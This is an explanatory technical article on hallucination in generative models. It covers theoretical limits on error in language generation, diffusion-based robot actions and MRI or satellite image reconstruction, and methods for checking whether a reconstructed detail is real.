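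Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently reached a similar result with a weaker requirement for breadth. At some point the examples stop and the learner continues alone. The examples and all the learner's outputs, from before and after that point, must together cover the whole language. Even this is impossible for some lists of regular languages, which are among the simplest that computer scientists study.

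These definitions concern which strings a generator can output, not how often it outputs them. A standard language model gives every string a probability above zero, so by this measure it has breadth and hallucinates, even if it produces a false string only once in a trillion attempts. The theorems therefore show that full breadth conflicts with never hallucinating, but they don't establish a minimum error rate. A follow-up on noisy and incomplete examples, also titled *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025), cites newer work by Kleinberg and Wei that measures breadth by density, which allows for degrees of breadth.

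In the most practical result, Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable list of candidates if it also sees strings labeled as invalid. In the number example, the learner can assume "all whole numbers" until it sees −4 labeled as invalid, and then narrow its range. The researchers suggest that marking some of a model's outputs as wrong during post-training could have the same effect. However, the proof assumes an unlimited supply of labeled negative examples, and developers can label only a limited number.

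### Smooth generators and separate clusters

Many generators of images and robot movements turn random noise into an output instead of choosing tokens. A diffusion model refines the noise step by step, and a flow-matching model transforms it in a similar way. In both, a small change in the noise makes only a small change in the output, which causes errors if the valid outputs form separate clusters, or modes. If one noise value leads to the first cluster and another to the second, moving gradually between the two noise values moves the output across the gap between the clusters. Because the map is smooth, a whole region of noise values leads to outputs in the gap, so the generator sometimes produces one of these invalid outputs, an error called mode interpolation.

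*Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) applies the idea to robots whose controllers turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Soh and Lim count an action as a hallucination if it is physically invalid, such as a path through a solid object. In their example, a robot can reach a microwave by going left or right around a kitchen island. A smooth generator that produces both left and right paths must sometimes produce one that runs into the island. Soh and Lim assume that the controller knows the robot's situation perfectly, so missing information doesn't cause this error, although it can cause errors when software reconstructs an image from too few measurements.

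They also prove a lower bound on the rate. Suppose there are M clusters of valid actions, at least 2W apart, with a forbidden zone of width W around each. Let L be the largest factor by which the generator stretches a change in the noise, and let the noise follow a normal distribution. Then

H ≥ Σ_i [Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_i) + W/L) − p_i] − q

where H is the probability of a hallucinated action and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bound needs L to hold only for noise within some distance of zero. The probability that the noise falls within that distance and leads to cluster i is p_i, and the probability that it falls farther out is q.

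Suppose −1 means "left", 1 means "right" and everything between them is a collision. A generator multiplies a single noise value by 10 and clips the result to between −1 and 1. It produces a collision whenever the noise is between −0.1 and 0.1, which happens in 8% of draws. The bound also gives 8%, with W = 1, L = 10 and p_i = 0.46 for each side. Multiplying by 100 instead reduces both figures to 0.8%.

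So the rate can't be zero while the generator covers both clusters, but a steeper map can make it very small. But developers usually want smooth maps, because they make training more stable. The other way to reduce the rate is to drop a cluster, so that the robot always goes left, which is mode collapse again. More data doesn't remove the choice between the two.

Soh and Lim trained a diffusion model on actions that formed two clusters, and noise values near the boundary produced forbidden actions between the clusters. In their tests of diffusion and flow-matching models, the hallucination rate could rise roughly in proportion to the number of clusters covered. It also grew with W/L, where L was estimated. Both trends agree with the bound.

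Their remedy is to make a discrete choice first, such as "left", and then generate a smooth movement within that cluster. Language models make a discrete choice at every token, so the argument doesn't apply directly to ordinary text. For a robot, a separate planner can make the choice before the movement generator starts, but the planner then has to avoid choosing a blocked route.

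## How is unavoidable hallucination bounded in image reconstruction?

Suppose an image has two pixels and a scanner records only their sum. The realistic images are (1, 0), with the left pixel bright, and (0, 1), with the right pixel bright. Both give a measurement of 1, so no program can tell from the measurement which is the true image.

The distance between the two images is √2, or about 1.41. Whatever image z a program returns, the triangle inequality gives

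√2 = ‖(1, 0) − (0, 1)‖ ≤ ‖(1, 0) − z‖ + ‖z − (0, 1)‖

so the error on at least one of them is √2/2 (about 0.71) or more. A program that always returns (1, 0) makes no error when that is the true image, but otherwise it puts a bright spot in the wrong place. A program that returns the average, (0.5, 0.5), has an error of 0.71 in both cases, the smallest worst-case error possible. Its gray output isn't a realistic image, but a viewer can see that it is uninformative, whereas the misplaced spot looks real.

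### Feasible sets and kernel size

The forward model is the known process that turns an image into a measurement. Iagaru and colleagues write it as

y = f(x) + e

where x is a realistic image, f(x) is its measurement without noise, and e is noise smaller than some level ε. The feasible set of a measurement y contains every realistic image that could have produced y. Its diameter is the distance between its two most different members, and the worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all possible measurements. In the two-pixel case, both are √2.

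Noise enlarges feasible sets. Suppose (0.6, 0.6), which sums to 1.2, is also a realistic image. Without noise, a measurement of 1.2 could only have come from that image. With noise of up to 0.15, a measurement of 1.1 could have come from any of the three images.

The kernel of a linear forward model is the set of changes to an image that leave its measurement the same, such as brightening one of the two pixels and darkening the other by the same amount. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) shows how large it can be in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 unknowns, so if the scanner records a quarter as many measurements, the kernel has 49,152 dimensions. A large kernel doesn't by itself make the feasible sets large, because their size also depends on which images are realistic, and most changes in the kernel would turn a brain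 scan into nonsense.

The two-pixel argument works for any two members of any feasible set. *On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* (2023) showed in general that the worst-case error of any reconstruction method is at least half the worst-case kernel size. The bound applies to both neural networks and older methods, whether or not their output looks realistic.

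### How an accurate method adds a false detail

The bound limits accuracy but doesn't explain how a false detail gets into an image. Gottschling and colleagues describe one way in a 2025 *SIAM Review* paper. Suppose a method accurately reconstructs an image x + d, where d is a detail, such as a small lesion, that hardly changes the measurement. A patient with the same image but no lesion gives almost the same measurement, so if the method responds smoothly to its input, it will draw the lesion in that patient's image too.

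Suppose the method's error on x + d is at most δ, the detail d and the noise each change the measurement by at most δ, and the method magnifies differences between measurements by a factor of at most L. The noisy measurement of x then differs from the measurement of x + d by at most 2δ, so the two reconstructions differ by at most 2Lδ. Adding the method's error on x + d puts the reconstruction of x within (1 + 2L)δ of the false image x + d.

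To demonstrate this, Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct a brain image containing two artificial details from 20% of the usual MRI data. One detail, a Mickey Mouse figure, was in the kernel, meaning that it did not change the measurements. The other, a thumb, clearly changed them. When they gave the network measurements of the same brain without either detail, its reconstruction included Mickey Mouse but not the thumb.

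A method could avoid this by reacting strongly to tiny differences between measurements, but then noise could also change its output greatly. Suppose it reconstructs two images x and x′ to within η, although their measurements differ by at most η. It must then magnify some small difference between measurements by a factor of at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

If the images are 1 apart and η is 0.01, this factor is 98. In a test of three networks, the one trained on noise-free measurements was the most accurate and the least stable, and the one trained on very noisy measurements was the reverse.

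Two other results in *The troublesome kernel* are weaker than they sound. One shows that a method with small errors on its training and test images can still hallucinate on nearly all other realistic images. But the proof chooses the set of realistic images after fixing the method, much as the diagonal argument chooses a "truth" that contradicts the models on its list. Gottschling and colleagues also prove that an algorithm designed for a known set of realistic images can avoid these errors. The other result is that hallucinations caused by noise "are not rare events". For an arbitrary noise distribution, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of hallucination is above zero, so it could be tiny. It guarantees a high probability for some normally distributed noise with a suitably chosen mean.

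### What a measurement-consistent method can invent

Iagaru and colleagues turn these ideas into limits on the size of a false detail. In their definition, a method hallucinates a detail d of size η on a true image x if three conditions hold:

- The false image x + d is realistic.
- For every noise pattern in some chosen set, the reconstruction is within η of x + d and at least η away from x.
- For at least one of those noise patterns, the method returns x + d itself.

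A hallucination can add, remove or replace a detail, so an erased lesion also counts. Researchers can measure distance within a region of interest, because a small lesion hardly affects an average over a whole scan.

The limits depend on whether the method is measurement-consistent and whether its output is realistic. A method is measurement-consistent if applying the forward model to its reconstruction reproduces the measurement to within the noise level ε. The reconstruction is realistic if it belongs to the set of realistic images.

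| Limit | Conditions on the method |
|---|---|
| The worst-case error is at least half the kernel size | None |
| An invented detail changes the noise-free measurement by at most 2ε | Measurement-consistent |
| No invented detail is larger than the kernel size | Measurement-consistent, with realistic output |
| For some true image, the method invents a detail of any given size below half the diameter | Realistic output, and either very stable or measurement-consistent with nearly identical outputs |

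The limit of 2ε follows from the triangle inequality. The measurement is within ε of f(x), since the noise is smaller than ε. If a measurement-consistent method returns x + d, then f(x + d) is also within ε of the measurement, so f(x) and f(x + d) are at most 2ε apart. Such a method therefore can't add a false tumor that would have changed the measurement by more than 2ε.

The kernel size limits invented details because the true image and any realistic, measurement-consistent reconstruction both belong to the feasible set. The distance between them is therefore at most the set's diameter.

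The last row of the table shows why some hallucination is unavoidable. Suppose a method's outputs for one measurement are all within η of each other, and η is less than half the diameter of the feasible set. Then the set has two members more than 2η apart, so at least one is more than η from any given output. If that member is the true image, the method has returned a realistic image with a false detail. Much the same happens if the output hardly changes when noise changes the measurement. Developers often add noise to the training measurements to make a network stable, but Iagaru and colleagues conclude that this does not protect against hallucination.

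The result doesn't apply to a method that fails one of its conditions. In the two-pixel case, the gray average fits the measurement but isn't realistic, while a program that returned both (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have outputs that are far apart. A diffusion model can come close to the second approach by drawing many reconstructions, although the doctor then has to interpret several images. Drawing many reconstructions doesn't lower the worst-case error as Iagaru and colleagues define it, because they judge a set of outputs by its worst member.

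They also give an exact condition for hallucinating details of size at least 2η. A realistic, measurement-consistent method hallucinates d on x precisely when, for the same measurements, it would be accurate to within η if x + d were the true image, and exactly right at least once. The method therefore cannot reconstruct both images correctly from those measurements. The condition also helps to check a detail without the true image, by replacing the detail with a realistic alternative that fits the same measurement.

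Under these guarantees, a large feasible set means that some realistic image would make the reconstruction badly wrong, but the patient's actual anatomy may still match the reconstruction. The guarantees also require the output to belong to the set of realistic images, which nobody can fully list for human brains. Iagaru and colleagues acknowledge that no general method can guarantee this. Still, they establish that a better network can't remove the ambiguity, and that removing it requires more measurements, less noise or a narrower set of realistic images.

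### Estimating the diameter from a data set

Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter of the feasible set for a measurement y from a collection of realistic images. They keep each image x for which f(x) is within ε of y. These images approximate the feasible set, and the largest distance between any two of them is the estimated diameter.

The estimate can be smaller than the true diameter but never larger, because every image that passes belongs to the true feasible set and no two images in that set are farther apart than its diameter. Adding images to the collection never lowers the estimate. It converges to the true diameter if the images are independent random draws from a distribution that gives every region of the set of realistic images some probability.

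Half the estimated diameter is therefore a safe lower bound on the worst-case error, even with little data. The full estimate isn't a safe upper limit on hallucinations, because the collection may not include the most different images that fit the measurements. A collection that is too small can even give an estimate of zero, as one containing only (1, 0) would in the two-pixel case.

### Digits, brains and satellite images

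The digit experiment used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Iagaru and colleagues blurred and shrank the images, then trained three copies of one network to restore them, one at each noise level (0, 0.3 and 0.6). They left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. The closest shrunken images were 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so the higher noise levels were enough to confuse some digits with others.

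The researchers checked the first 100 test images for hallucinations. The network trained without noise produced none, and its digits were almost perfect, including the three kinds it had never seen. The network trained at noise level 0.3 produced some hallucinations, and the one trained at 0.6 produced more and worse ones. This agrees with the theory, since the estimated kernel size also rose with the noise. It isn't a strong test, because noise makes any reconstruction harder. The kernel size of zero in the noise-free case also depends on the collection, in which no two digits happened to shrink to exactly the same image.

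One network turned a 4 into a 9. Across 51 noisy measurements, its output stayed within 0.70 of the 9 and at least 0.90 from the true 4, so by the definition it hallucinated a detail of any size between 0.70 and 0.90. For a 7 that the network reconstructed correctly, the same calculation gave sizes from 0.17 to 0.37. Even harmless imperfections therefore have a size under the definition, and experts still have to decide what size matters.

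For brain MRI, the researchers used more than 16,500 image slices and simulated a scan accelerated eightfold. Their automatic search found no usable pairs of slices. Even for the two slices with the most similar measurements, a network's reconstructions showed details that distinguished them, so noise could not explain the difference between the measurements. Thousands of slices were therefore too few to estimate a single diameter, which is a serious practical limitation.

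They instead constructed pairs by replacing the central ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, in 2,000 scans with one from another scan. They kept only the part of each change that left the measurement almost the same. After they removed pairs whose measurements differed too much or whose reconstructions did not fit, 1,686 remained. The larger of the network's two errors on each pair was rarely as low as the bound, which is half the distance between the two images, but it was of the same order of magnitude. To reach the bound, the network would have had to return the average of the two images, but it usually returned something that matched neither.

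The satellite experiment tested sharpening images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites from 10 meters per pixel to 2.5. The data set had only 179 pairs of images, too few for the search to succeed on whole images. Iagaru and colleagues therefore cut them into more than 160,000 patches, each 16 pixels wide at high resolution, and the search then found many patches with nearly the same low-resolution version. A diffusion model's errors were close to the lower bound, which suggests that it returned something near the middle of the feasible set, with blur instead of sharp detail.

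In the brain and satellite experiments, the researchers compared one reconstruction with two images, so the triangle inequality kept the error from falling below the bound. The results therefore show how tight the bound is but don't test whether it holds. The patches may also make the problem look more ambiguous than it is. A patch of farmland might fit a low-resolution measurement from the middle of a forest, but the surrounding trees make farmland unlikely there.

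### The price of realism

The gray average and the misplaced spot are examples of a more general conflict between accuracy and realism. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) shows that, past a certain point, a reconstruction method can gain realism only by losing accuracy. Accuracy is measured by distortion, the average difference between the method's outputs and the true images. Realism, or perceptual quality, depends on how closely the outputs as a group resemble real images as a group. The conflict exists for every measure of distortion.

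For squared error there is an exact formula, which *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) derived and *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

P is the largest distance allowed between the distribution of outputs and the distribution of real images, so P = 0 means perfect realism. The distance is Wasserstein-2, the smallest root-mean-square distance that the images of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. D(P) is the smallest average squared error possible under that limit. D* is the smallest possible with no limit, which a method achieves by returning the average of all candidate images, weighted by their probability. P* is the distance between the distribution of these averages and that of real images.

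Suppose the two-pixel images are equally common. The gray average always has a squared error of 0.5, so D* is 0.5. Its distance from each real image is 0.71, so P* is 0.71 and (P*)² is 0.5. The formula gives D(0) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A program that picks one of the two images at random produces perfectly realistic output. It is right half the time and otherwise has a squared error of 2, so its average squared error is also 1.

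Perfect realism thus doubles the smallest possible squared error in this example, and in general it never has to more than double it. A doubling corresponds to a loss of 3 decibels in the usual measure of image quality. A compromise can add much less error. In the example, going halfway from the gray average to perfect realism raises the squared error only from 0.5 to 0.625.

Iagaru and colleagues require a different kind of realism, in which each output must be a possible image. A program that always returns (1, 0) meets this requirement. But because it never returns (0, 1), its outputs as a group are 1 away from the real distribution, farther than the gray average at 0.71. A method that always draws healthy brains could fail in the same way, even if every scan looked perfect.

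Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove a similar result for uncertainty instead of average error. They measure uncertainty by entropy power, which describes how widely a random quantity is spread:

N(X | Y) = (1 / 2πe) · exp(2h(X | Y) / n)

Here h(X | Y) is the entropy of the true image X given the measurement Y, and n is the number of pixels. This quantity is the inherent uncertainty of the problem, and no method's error can have less. Cohen and colleagues prove that the error of a perfectly realistic method has at least twice this uncertainty. Such a method must draw its output from the same distribution as the true image, given the measurement. For a given measurement, the output and the true image then vary independently, and each adds its own uncertainty to the error.

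In tests of algorithms that fill in missing parts of pictures, the more realistic algorithms also hallucinated more. But entropy power doesn't count invented details, and it can miss obvious ambiguity. In the two-pixel case, the only candidates are two exact images, so entropy power is zero, and so is twice the inherent uncertainty. The worst-case kernel size is more informative there.

### From worst-case to average error

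A worst-case bound can be far from what users experience. Suppose (1, 0) is the true image 99% of the time. A program that always returns it has an average error of only 0.014, although its worst-case error is 1.41 and no program can get the worst case below 0.71. Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues (2025), in *Average Kernel Sizes*, therefore replace the largest distance in a feasible set with an average over pairs. With the same number of sampled images for each measurement, the average kernel size is

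A = (average over measurements and pairs of ‖x − x′‖^p)^(1/p)

where p = 1 corresponds to the average error and p = 2 to the root mean squared error. They prove that the smallest error any method can achieve on the sampled data lies between A/2 and A. In the example with p = 1, two random draws differ about 2% of the time, so A is 0.028 and the lower bound is 0.014, almost exactly what the program achieves.

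A program can have an excellent average and still make the errors that matter most in medicine. If the 1% of images were those with a lesion, the program would erase every lesion and its average would still be excellent.

The inequality holds for the sampled images themselves, with no assumption about how anyone chose them. Researchers can calculate the bound before training a network, as long as they can generate several images that fit each measurement. Gottschling and colleagues did this for a microscope that locates single glowing molecules. They took 25 measurements in each of four settings, from a bright molecule with little background light (1) to a dim one with much more (4), and sampled 1,501 possible solutions for each measurement. The table gives errors in nanometers on the sampled data:

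| Setting | Lower bound (A/2) | Average of the sampled positions | Maximum-likelihood estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 11.6 | 16.7 |

The average of the sampled positions is the best possible estimate, although its error is about 1.41 times the bound in every row. This gap is a mathematical consequence of using squared error. With many samples per measurement, the average's error is always about √2 times the bound of A/2. The bound is exact when there are two images per measurement, as in the two-pixel case.

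For linear forward models, a shortcut needs only one image per measurement. It splits the image into a part that affects the measurement and a part that doesn't, called the kernel part, then reverses the sign of the kernel part. For (1, 0), the parts are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and the reversal gives (0, 1). The new image has the same measurement, and its distance from the original is twice the size of the kernel part. If both images are realistic, the average size of the kernel part is a lower bound on the average error.

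Gottschling and colleagues applied this to sharpening 119 satellite images. On the data set enlarged with reversed images, the lower bound on the root mean squared error was 144.9. Bicubic interpolation, a simple formula with no training, had an error of 161.4, so no method could reduce that error by more than about 10%. A diffusion model had a higher error of 184.1, as one would expect if it gave up accuracy for sharper images.

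The shortcut depends on the reversed images being realistic, which the researchers checked by eye. Reversing the kernel part flips the contrast of the finest detail, so a thin dark road might become a light line with dark edges. If such scenes never occur, a method that has learned to rule them out could have a lower error on real images than the bound.

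## How can a detail in a reconstructed image be checked without the true image?

A doctor with a reconstructed scan has no true image to compare it with. She can check a suspicious detail against the measurement, scans of other patients and her knowledge of anatomy. Developers have true images for their test cases, but the scores they usually report can be good even when a reconstruction contains a small false structure.

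### Good scores and false structures

Suppose two methods reconstruct an image of 320 × 320 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. The first has a typical error of 0.03 per pixel but also adds a false lesion of 10 × 10 pixels, each off by 0.5. The second has a typical error of 0.035 everywhere and adds no false lesion. The root mean squared error over the whole image is 0.034 for the first method and 0.035 for the second, so the method that added the lesion scores better. Within the lesion's area the errors are 0.5 and 0.035, but a tester would have to know which area to measure.

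Realism scores miss false details for a different reason. FID (Fréchet inception distance), a common one, compares a collection of reconstructions with a collection of real images, so a program that gave each patient a real brain scan from someone else could get a nearly perfect FID.

Images can receive high overall quality ratings even when they contain artifacts. In the clinical study mentioned earlier, Hakim and colleagues (2026, *American Journal of Neuroradiology*) tested Deep Resolve Boost, Siemens software for reconstructing accelerated scans, and found new artifacts in 84.8% of accelerated brain MRI sequences. Iagaru and colleagues also quote the study as finding that 94.5% of the accelerated sequences had good or fair quality, but that the new artifacts commonly affected the brainstem and deep gray matter. Artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3%, and the hippocampus, brainstem and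 cerebellum were harder to make out.

Many artifacts are harmless, but some look like disease. *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* describes false cartilage damage in a joint scan. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller, 2025) lists hallucinations among the potential artifacts of commercial AI tools for faster MRI.

AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, reports that four radiologists compared scans from 2023 with scans from 2025, after a switch to deep-learning reconstruction. They preferred the newer scans for noise and sharpness and found no significant difference in artifacts. If the two sets came from different patients, as seems likely, the radiologists would have had little chance of noticing a missing detail or a realistic invented one. The European Society of Radiology's *Complexities of deep learning-based undersampled MR image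 reconstruction* concludes that no single metric fully captures an image's diagnostic value and suggests that radiologists learn to recognize artifacts that occur only in AI-generated images.

### Putting the image back through the forward model

The simplest check is whether the reconstruction is measurement-consistent, meaning that the measurement calculated from it matches the real one to within the noise. If it doesn't, the image, the forward model or the assumed noise level is wrong.

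In the two-pixel scanner, suppose the measured sum is 1 and the noise is at most 0.1. The image (1, 0.3) fails the check because its sum is 1.3, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) both pass. A failure is therefore strong evidence of an error, but the check can't detect errors that leave the measurement unchanged.

If the check uses only the total mismatch, it can also miss details that do change the measurement. Suppose a scanner takes 10,000 readings, each with noise of about 0.01. The combined noise is about 1 (√10,000 × 0.01), so a tester might accept any mismatch up to 1.2. An invented detail that shifts 25 readings by 0.1 each raises the mismatch only to about 1.12, so the image passes. A tester would probably notice those 25 errors by checking readings individually, because each is ten times the usual noise.

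Testers also have to know how much noise to allow. Iagaru and colleagues did not know the noise level for fastMRI, the public dataset used in their brain experiments, so in one experiment they rejected reconstructions whose signal-to-noise ratio, with the mismatch treated as noise, fell below 26. Lowering this threshold lets more false details through, while raising it rejects good images.

Developers can build the check into the reconstruction itself. Zeller, writing for Siemens in *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, says that constraints force Deep Resolve Boost to agree with the raw data. Hakim and colleagues still found new artifacts in its images. The artifacts may lie in parts of the image that the measurement doesn't determine, or the constraints may allow small deviations.

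### The measured and unmeasured parts

Bhadra and colleagues also split a reconstruction into a measured part and a kernel part, which they call the null-space part. They include in the null-space part any component that the scanner records too faintly to recover reliably. If the scanner records a component at 1% of its strength, recovering it means multiplying the recorded signal by 100, which also multiplies the noise by 100.

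A standard formula (the truncated pseudoinverse) estimates the measured part directly from the measurement, without assumptions about what brains look like. In the two-pixel case, a measurement of 1 gives (0.5, 0.5). Suppose a program returns (1.1, 0.1). The measured part of that image is (0.6, 0.6), and subtracting the direct estimate leaves (0.1, 0.1), so its measured part is 0.1 too bright in both pixels. This calculation doesn't need the true image, although noise can also contribute to the difference.

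The unmeasured part of that reconstruction is (0.5, −0.5). If the true image is (0, 1), its unmeasured part is (−0.5, 0.5). The difference, (1, −1), is the misplaced bright spot, and calculating it requires the true image. The null-space map is therefore a tool for developers, who can use it to separate errors caused by a method's prior expectations from errors with other causes.

Bhadra and colleagues tried this on simulated MRI scans with a third of the usual data. They trained a neural network on 2,500 images of adult brains and compared it with two methods that need no training images. On 69 new adult images, the network hallucinated less than the other two. On 69 images of children, from a different data set and different scanners, it lost this advantage and produced false structures. In one adult image, all three methods produced the same false structure, which the null-space map did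 not flag. The researchers attributed it to a disturbance they had added to the measurements, so by their definition it was not a hallucination, although it could still mislead a radiologist.

The maps contain many small errors that would not affect a diagnosis, so the researchers also filtered the maps to highlight coherent structures. Their filter discarded regions of fewer than 100 pixels, which could remove a small lesion. They present this filter only as a simple example and say that the right one depends on the medical task.

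### Replacing a detail

Detail replacement, the method of Iagaru and colleagues, does not need the true image even for the unmeasured part. A radiologist who wonders whether a cyst is real, or whether the software has erased one, asks if a different detail in the same place would also fit the measurement. The method has four steps:

1. Check that the reconstruction z looks realistic and fits the measurement.
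2. Copy an alternative detail from another scan to the same place, and calculate how it would change z.
3. Keep only the unmeasured part of that change and add it to z, blending the edges.
4. Judge whether the new image is realistic.

The new image is built to fit the measurement about as well as the old one. If it is realistic and clearly different, it could be the true image, and the measurement can't show which of the two is right. If it looks unrealistic or hardly differs from z, the measurement rules out the chosen alternative.

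In the two-pixel case, suppose z is (1, 0). Replacing it with (0, 1) adds (−1, 1), which leaves the sum unchanged, so step 3 keeps the whole change. The resulting image, (0, 1), is realistic, so the position of the bright spot is uncertain. Replacing z with (1, 1) adds (0, 1), but step 3 keeps only the unmeasured part, (−0.5, 0.5). The result is the gray image (0.5, 0.5), which isn't realistic, so the measurement rules out two bright pixels.

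Iagaru and colleagues applied the method to MRI scans accelerated eightfold. In one test they pasted a pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac near the center of the brain, from one patient's scan into the scan of a patient without one. After step 3 the cyst looked almost the same as in the scan it came from, and the whole image was realistic. They then simulated a measurement of the image with the cyst and gave it to a neural network, which produced an image without the cyst.

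The network missed the cyst completely. In all 11 reconstructions, each with slightly different noise, the cyst's area was at least 90 times closer to the image without the cyst than to the image with it. The network did not draw a cyst when reconstructing the original scan, but a different network could, and its image would still pass the consistency check. Images with blood vessels added or removed also looked realistic, and the network's reconstructions didn't show those changes either.

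Much of a mass taken from another scan did affect the measurement, so step 3 left something that no longer resembled the original mass. A method that fits the measurement therefore could not have invented the full mass. The researchers could not decide whether the weakened version was realistic. If it was, a patient could have a fainter mass that the network would miss. The measurement rules out this mass in that place, but not necessarily every mass.

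The same test works on satellite images. Replacing intact buildings with damaged ones gave a realistic picture, so no method could determine the buildings' condition from the low-resolution image alone. Trying to remove a group of houses only blurred them, so the houses in the reconstruction were probably real.

The main weakness of detail replacement is that it tests only the alternatives a user thinks of. Even if three replacements look unrealistic, an untested fourth might look realistic. The work is also manual, and the blending in step 3 slightly changes the measurement, although Iagaru and colleagues say the change is usually no larger than the noise. They suggest that generative models could automate the search for alternatives if developers could ensure that the results stay realistic.

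### Drawing many reconstructions

When a diffusion model draws many reconstructions from one measurement, a program can calculate how much each pixel varies between them and mark the areas that vary most as doubtful. If the model returns the two-pixel image (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.5, so both are marked as doubtful. But if it always returns (1, 0), the standard deviation is zero and the bright spot looks certain, even though (0, 1) fits the measurement equally well.

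Iagaru and colleagues point out that variation among a model's reconstructions is a reliable guide only if its outputs follow the true distribution of images, which nobody can yet guarantee. They also note that a diffusion model's 11 reconstructions of a satellite scene can contain various details that all differ from the real ones. Rare possibilities are also easy to miss. If a lesion should appear in one reconstruction out of 20, there is a 60% chance that ten will all lack it.

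Some related methods compare whole distributions instead of single pixels. Sampson and Melchior (2023) compare the distribution of possible images before and after the measurement. If the measurement hardly changes it, the details come mainly from the model's expectations. The Hallucination Index, which Tivnan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the Hellinger distance between the method's outputs and a reference distribution. For a list of possible images with probabilities p under the method and q under the reference, this distance is

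H = √(1 − Σ √(p · q))

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the reference. Suppose the reference gives the two-pixel images (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of one half each. A program that always returns (1, 0) is then at a distance of 0.54, while one that picks between the two at random is at 0, even though it is wrong half the time. If the reference is instead the true image, say (0, 1), the first program is at 1 and the second at 0.54, but the tester then needs the true image.

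CHEM, a 2025 method by Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, uses wavelets to look for hallucinated texture. Wavelets separate an image into details of different sizes at different places. This helps with the averaging problem because a small false structure produces a few large values instead of being lost in a total. For two pixels, the simplest wavelet transform records their sum and their difference. The scanner measures the sum, so the misplaced spot affects only the difference. A program still needs a standard for deciding whether a detail isolated this way is false.

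### Error ranges from earlier patients

Conformal methods calculate an error range from earlier cases in which the truth is known. Suppose a hospital has full scans of 99 patients and reconstructs each scan from reduced data. For every patient, it records the error in the average brightness of some region. If the 90th smallest error is 0.2, the hospital can report the region's brightness in a new patient as the reconstructed value plus or minus 0.2. The new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the range contains the true value with a probability of at least 90%. In general, for n earlier patients and an accepted failure rate α, the hospital uses the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest error.

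This guarantee holds however the reconstruction method works, and it doesn't require knowledge of the forward model. But the new patient must come from the same population as the earlier ones, so ranges calculated from adults might fail for the children in Bhadra and colleagues' test.

The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. If 2% of patients have a certain lesion, the range could be wrong for all of them and still be right for 90% of patients overall. Some conformal methods instead limit the expected share of wrong pixels in an image. With 320 × 320 pixels, a limit of 10% allows more than 10,000 wrong pixels, enough to cover a hundred lesions of 10 × 10 pixels.

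### What people notice

Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, measured how much the true image helps people to find unfaithful details. They changed an existing diffusion method to make it less likely to add unsupported content, then asked three readers to compare the old and new reconstructions of 1,000 photographs of faces. The readers did this once without the true photograph and once with it. The table counts the photographs for which most readers preferred the new method, those for which most preferred the old one, and ties:

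| Task | Without the true image (new / old / tie) | With the true image (new / old / tie) |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a missing square | 68 / 6 / 926 | 102 / 10 / 888 |
| Removing Gaussian blur | 7 / 6 / 987 | 25 / 4 / 971 |
| Removing motion blur | 2 / 4 / 994 | 23 / 5 / 972 |

Readers clearly favored the new method on the blurred photographs only when they could see the true image, and even then for only a few photographs. Without it, they found almost no difference between the methods. Jin and colleagues distinguish visible artifacts, which people can often find from the reconstruction alone, from plausible details that are wrong. The reconstructions of the blurred photographs seem to have contained mainly plausible but wrong details. When the methods had to fill in a missing square, which leaves more room for invention, readers noticed more differences even without the true image.

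The new method had a worse FID in all three tasks, rising from 45.4 to 50.4 for the missing squares (lower is better), although readers who saw the true image preferred it. A developer who chose by FID would have kept the older, less faithful method.

When two images tie, both may be wrong, because the two methods are closely related and may make the same mistake. On a more varied collection of blurred photographs, readers with the true image preferred the new method in 8 cases and the old one in 3, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists may also do better with anatomy than these readers did with strangers' faces. Even so, the comparison only ranks the two methods and can't show whether a particular detail in an image is correct.

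### What the checks require

| Check | Known forward model | Judgment of what is realistic | True images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement consistency | Yes | No | No |
| Null-space map | Yes, and linear | No | Yes, for the image under test |
| Detail replacement | Yes, and linear | Yes | No, but other scans to copy from |
| Variation between reconstructions | Usually | Yes, built into the model | Usually, to train the model |
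| Conformal range | No | No | Yes, for earlier patients |
| Human comparison | No | Yes | Not required, but very helpful |

The forward model is often only an approximation. Bhadra et al. and Iagaru et al. both simulated a scanner with a single receiver coil, but the original fastMRI scans used several coils at once. Some applications have no simple forward model. In virtual tissue staining, for example, software turns a picture of unstained tissue into one that looks chemically stained. Huang et al. (2025), who work on detecting hallucinations in these images, warn of errors ranging from slight changes in structure or color to "entirely fabricated content". The consistency check is hard to apply to these images because no simple formula converts a stained image back into an unstained one.

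Realism is even harder to judge. No general method can guarantee that an image is realistic, so a person usually has to judge it by eye. Someone also has to decide which details matter. A missed pineal cyst is often harmless, while a missed mass of the same size might not be, and none of the formulas account for this difference.

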